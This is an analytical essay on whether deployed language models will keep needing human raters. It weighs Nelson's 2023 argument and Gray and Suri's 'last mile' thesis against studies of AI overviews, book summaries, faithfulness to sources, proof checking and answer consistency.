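Google's strongest objection is to the choice of questions. OpenAI's trainers chose questions that had a single answer, would not go out of date and had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make something up. A third of them ask for a date, and 119 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but that outside evaluations were crucial to avoid conflicts of interest.

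The Times applied the error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That calculation is unsound because not every search produces an overview, and the test's difficult questions, such as those about Colombian municipalities, probably make the error rate too high for ordinary searches. Other choices make the rate lower. SimpleQA excludes facts that change, such as the ferry fare, and Oumi's accuracy figure covers only the fact the question asked for, so an overview with the right date and a false sentence after it counted as correct.

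Oumi's study is reasonable evidence that overviews got better at answering hard factual questions while their citations got worse. It does not show how often overviews mislead people in ordinary use. Outsiders cannot measure that because they don't know what people search for. Google had not published comprehensive accuracy figures when Ortiz wrote in July. It could measure this by drawing a random sample of real searches that produced an overview, removing personal details and paying independent experts to check the answers. A model judge could then extend their verdicts to a much larger sample.

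## Will deployed models always need human feedback?

Programs and model judges already do some of the checking that raters used to do, and they may eventually do all of it. In the 2023 essay *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, which Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, John P. Nelson argued that AI systems would go on needing people. Nelson imagines a language model trained on seven sentences about bears, three of which say that bears are secretly robots. The model is most likely to output this claim because it is the most common sentence in its training text. Real training text also contains contradictions and falsehoods, so Nelson thinks people have to tell a model what is worth repeating.

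### Nelson's argument

The essay's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A language model cannot compare, analyse or evaluate information. It can only produce text like the text people have written when doing these things.
2. It therefore depends on users, developers and contractors to tell it which answers are good. It needs this for each topic, however much good information about the topic is online.
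3. Knowledge changes, for example about salt and heart disease or early breast cancer screening. The model then needs extensive retraining.
4. Human workers "will always be needed" if the model is to keep improving or cover more subjects.

The essay's conclusion is more modest than its title. A model that nobody rates can keep answering questions, but on Nelson's account it will not get better at answering them. Even so, the premises do not support "always", because they describe the chatbots of early 2023, and later models might overcome those chatbots' weaknesses. Nelson said that models could not summarise a plot accurately, or read an encyclopedia page and say only what is consistent with it. Researchers have since tested later models on similar tasks.

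### Plot summaries

Nelson found that ChatGPT summarised *The Lord of the Rings* with only a few mistakes. Its summaries of *The Pirates of Penzance* and *The Left Hand of Darkness* used the right names but mostly the wrong events. Nelson suspected that the model had received less training on fiction, and thought good Wikipedia pages about these works had not helped because "the model needs feedback, not just content".

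By 2025 even small models could give a fair account of a famous book from memory. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-4o-mini, summarise well-known books without seeing the text. The same models then compared each summary with one from the study guide SparkNotes and scored it from 1 to 10. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, where 6 meant that a summary had most of the major plot points but missed key details or characters. Because the books were all famous, the test gives little evidence about works as obscure as those ChatGPT failed on.

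Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested whether content helps models summarise books. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of each of 25 classics from memory and five from the full text. The two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. On average, both models' summaries were more complete when written from the full text, although nobody had given the models feedback on these books in between. Content alone therefore improved the summaries, contrary to Nelson's claim. Some summaries were more complete when written from memory, such as Gemini's of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. A complete summary can also be inaccurate, since it can cover every event and get some of them wrong.

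People still wrote more accurate summaries than models did in spring 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included Chinese web novels, scientific papers and EU laws. Crowdworkers ranked the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of source. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent.

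The models might have seen the human summaries in training, so the researchers had other crowdworkers write 120 new ones, and the human lead grew. For the novels, the lead in faithfulness was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The writers had up to two hours for each summary, and more capable models have come out since. The models had not matched careful people, but a gap of that size is a much less serious failing than getting the names right and the plot wrong.

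The study also provides evidence against Nelson's first premise. Excluding each model's judgements of its own work, the five models preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons, so they could recognise better work than they had produced. Having a model check its draft against the source and revise it helped only a little, reducing the rate at which people preferred the human summary on faithfulness from 68% to 64%.

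A model's ability to evaluate also depends on what it knows. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models with more knowledge caught more of their own false statements. A model is therefore poor at catching false statements about obscure subjects, where it is also most likely to make them.

### Keeping to a source

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test much like Nelson's encyclopedia test. People write requests about a long document, the model is told to answer only from that document, and model judges check whether it did. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a similar comparison run by the company Vectara. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the hallucination rates of selected models ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. These models could usually keep to a source, which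 Nelson had said was impossible, but users could not rely on them to make only supported statements. The figures are more than a year old and probably too high for the best models now.

Models do best on subjects that people have written a lot about. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that, without searching the web, models in the GPT-5 family could reduce their hallucination rate to about 1% on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics. This also counts against the second premise, that good information is not enough without feedback on the topic.

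### Proofs that need no rater

Mathematics is the clearest case in which nobody has to mark the answers. A developer can have a model attempt a theorem thousands of times, run a proof checker such as Lean on each attempt and train the model on the ones that pass. Nobody needs to know the proof beforehand, so a model can learn to write proofs that no rater could have shown it.

Nelson wrote that language models cannot reliably generate new knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent results that suggest otherwise. One is AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The other is a Lean proof, published by Levent Alpöge in November, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers.

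The method works only where someone can state the question formally and correctly. For example, a proof checker cannot determine whether a plot summary has left out something important.

### New facts without retraining

Nelson's third premise is right that knowledge changes, but a chatbot can often handle the change without retraining. In the ferry example, the operator puts the six-euro charge on its website in September. When a passenger asks about bicycles in October, a chatbot with live search queries a search engine and receives text from several pages. The software adds this text to the question, and the model answers from both. The model's parameters are the same as in August, but its answer can be right as early as the day the page changes.

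Changes in medical advice, which Nelson used as an example, can be handled in much the same way. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the best model nearly always detected a change when given evidence from the new guideline, but did not always fully incorporate the new guidance.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a system that looks up evidence before answering. On four of its tests, the evidence supported 79% to 86% of the claims in the system's factual answers. The result for one of the four, the up-to-date knowledge test FreshQA, rests on only 34 answers.

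Search also fails if it finds the old timetable, or if nobody has published the new fare. In the second case, a thumbs-down with a comment from a passenger who paid the fare at the quay may be the developer's only source. Nelson is right that even when search works, the chatbot depends on people, such as the ferry employee who updated the page. But the employee was informing passengers, not rating a chatbot, and would have done the same work if chatbots did not exist.

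### Right once, but not every time

Current models still make mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without search or other tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

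This is a strict measure. If c of a model's six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With six correct answers the chance is 1, and with five it is 5/15, or one-third. The score for a group is the product of the chances for its four questions, so one mistake in 24 answers costs the model two-thirds of the credit.

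GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. Its actual rate was much higher because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it consistently got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries. A developer who tests each question only once can easily miss this second half.

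The results do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, and they did not take the repeated test. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

A better argument for human checking is that people and models find different things difficult. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so what was hard for one tended to be easy for the other. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55%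 to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

A person who is less accurate than a model overall can still catch mistakes the model would miss. A second model may help less, because models often fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models got the same question wrong.

### Does automation keep creating work for people?

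Gray and Suri also expect a lasting need for human work, but for a different reason, which they call the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is the part of a job that people can do and machines cannot yet. People train and correct a new system until it can do a task, and then engineers give them the next one. New technology also creates new problems. For example, social media companies needed huge numbers of moderators only once the web had become part of everyday life. People keep thinking of new uses for AI, so the point at which human work is no longer needed keeps receding.

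Gray and Suri write that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans", but also that nobody can be sure whether full automation will ever arrive. Their five-year study included more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India. It is good evidence that attempts to automate work created new tasks for people in the 2010s, but a study of one decade cannot show that they always do.

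More recent examples follow the same cycle. OpenAI's automatic coding tests required thousands of reviews by engineers, and contractors now try to catch raters who secretly use chatbots, a job that didn't exist before chatbots. Mechanical Turk's closure is weak evidence against the claim, since much of its work had moved to other platforms. In an In These Times article, Krista Pawloski nevertheless writes that she and her colleagues were training "the algorithm that would one day replace us".

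The main problem with the argument is that a new task may not require human work. When Gray and Suri wrote, a search engine needed at least a few hundred pictures labelled by people before it could recognise a camelback couch. Fu and colleagues explain that summarising programs also used to need training on pairs of documents and summaries, whereas a current model needs only the text and an instruction. If a general model can do a new task immediately, the task creates no work for labellers.

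The amount of human work depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how long each one needs people. If both are steady,

tasks that need people at any time = new tasks per month × months until a machine can do each one

If 100 new tasks appear each month and each needs people for two years, people are working on 2,400 tasks at any time. If 400 appear each month but machines can do each one after three months, people are working on 1,200. The total amount of human work can therefore fall even if new tasks for people keep appearing forever.

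Gray and Suri make a stronger argument by comparison with the board game Go, which computers learned to play better than any person. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but nobody could list everything that makes a wedding venue the best one, and people would disagree about any such list. Better software may learn to predict what each couple would like, but couples would still want different things.

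### Supplying answers, checking them and choosing the standard

Nelson uses "feedback" for several kinds of work. People supply good answers for a model to learn from, check its answers, and decide what makes an answer good. A model may stop needing one kind of work but still need the others.

The evidence that models will always need people is weakest when it comes to supplying answers. A proof checker can reward a proof that nobody has written before, and search can give a model facts that were not in its training data. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as those of paid crowdworkers. People still have to supply facts that nobody has published, and to say what they prefer. These results show that a model does not need human examples for each topic, but not that a developer could do without them from the start, because all these models had already been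 through post-training.

The case for human checking is much stronger, at least outside formal proofs. Models still get easy questions wrong, and another model may make the same mistake. The need for human checks could shrink as model judges improve. But a developer can tell that a judge is good enough only by comparing its verdicts with independent evidence, such as an expert's opinion or, for the ferry fare, the company's record of what passengers paid.

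People's role in choosing the standard does not depend on how capable the models are. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked summaries that explain scientific papers to general readers. The human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers counted only statements found in the paper as correct, but recovered when they also accepted support from outside sources. Their explanation is that human writers more often add accurate background on purpose, while models more often make things up. A perfect fact-checker could establish that an added explanation was true, but whether it belonged in the summary would still depend on what the summary was for.

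A developer could also have a model write the standard. The developer would then be responsible for adopting it, and users, regulators and people described in the answers could still object. A more accurate model would not settle such a dispute, because it is about who has the right to set the standard.

Choosing a standard takes far fewer people than rating answers. Nelson wrote about the "many, many human workers hidden behind the screen", but a small group of employees can set the rules for a chatbot with a billion users, and raters usually have no say in those rules. People could therefore still be needed to choose standards even if most rating jobs disappeared.
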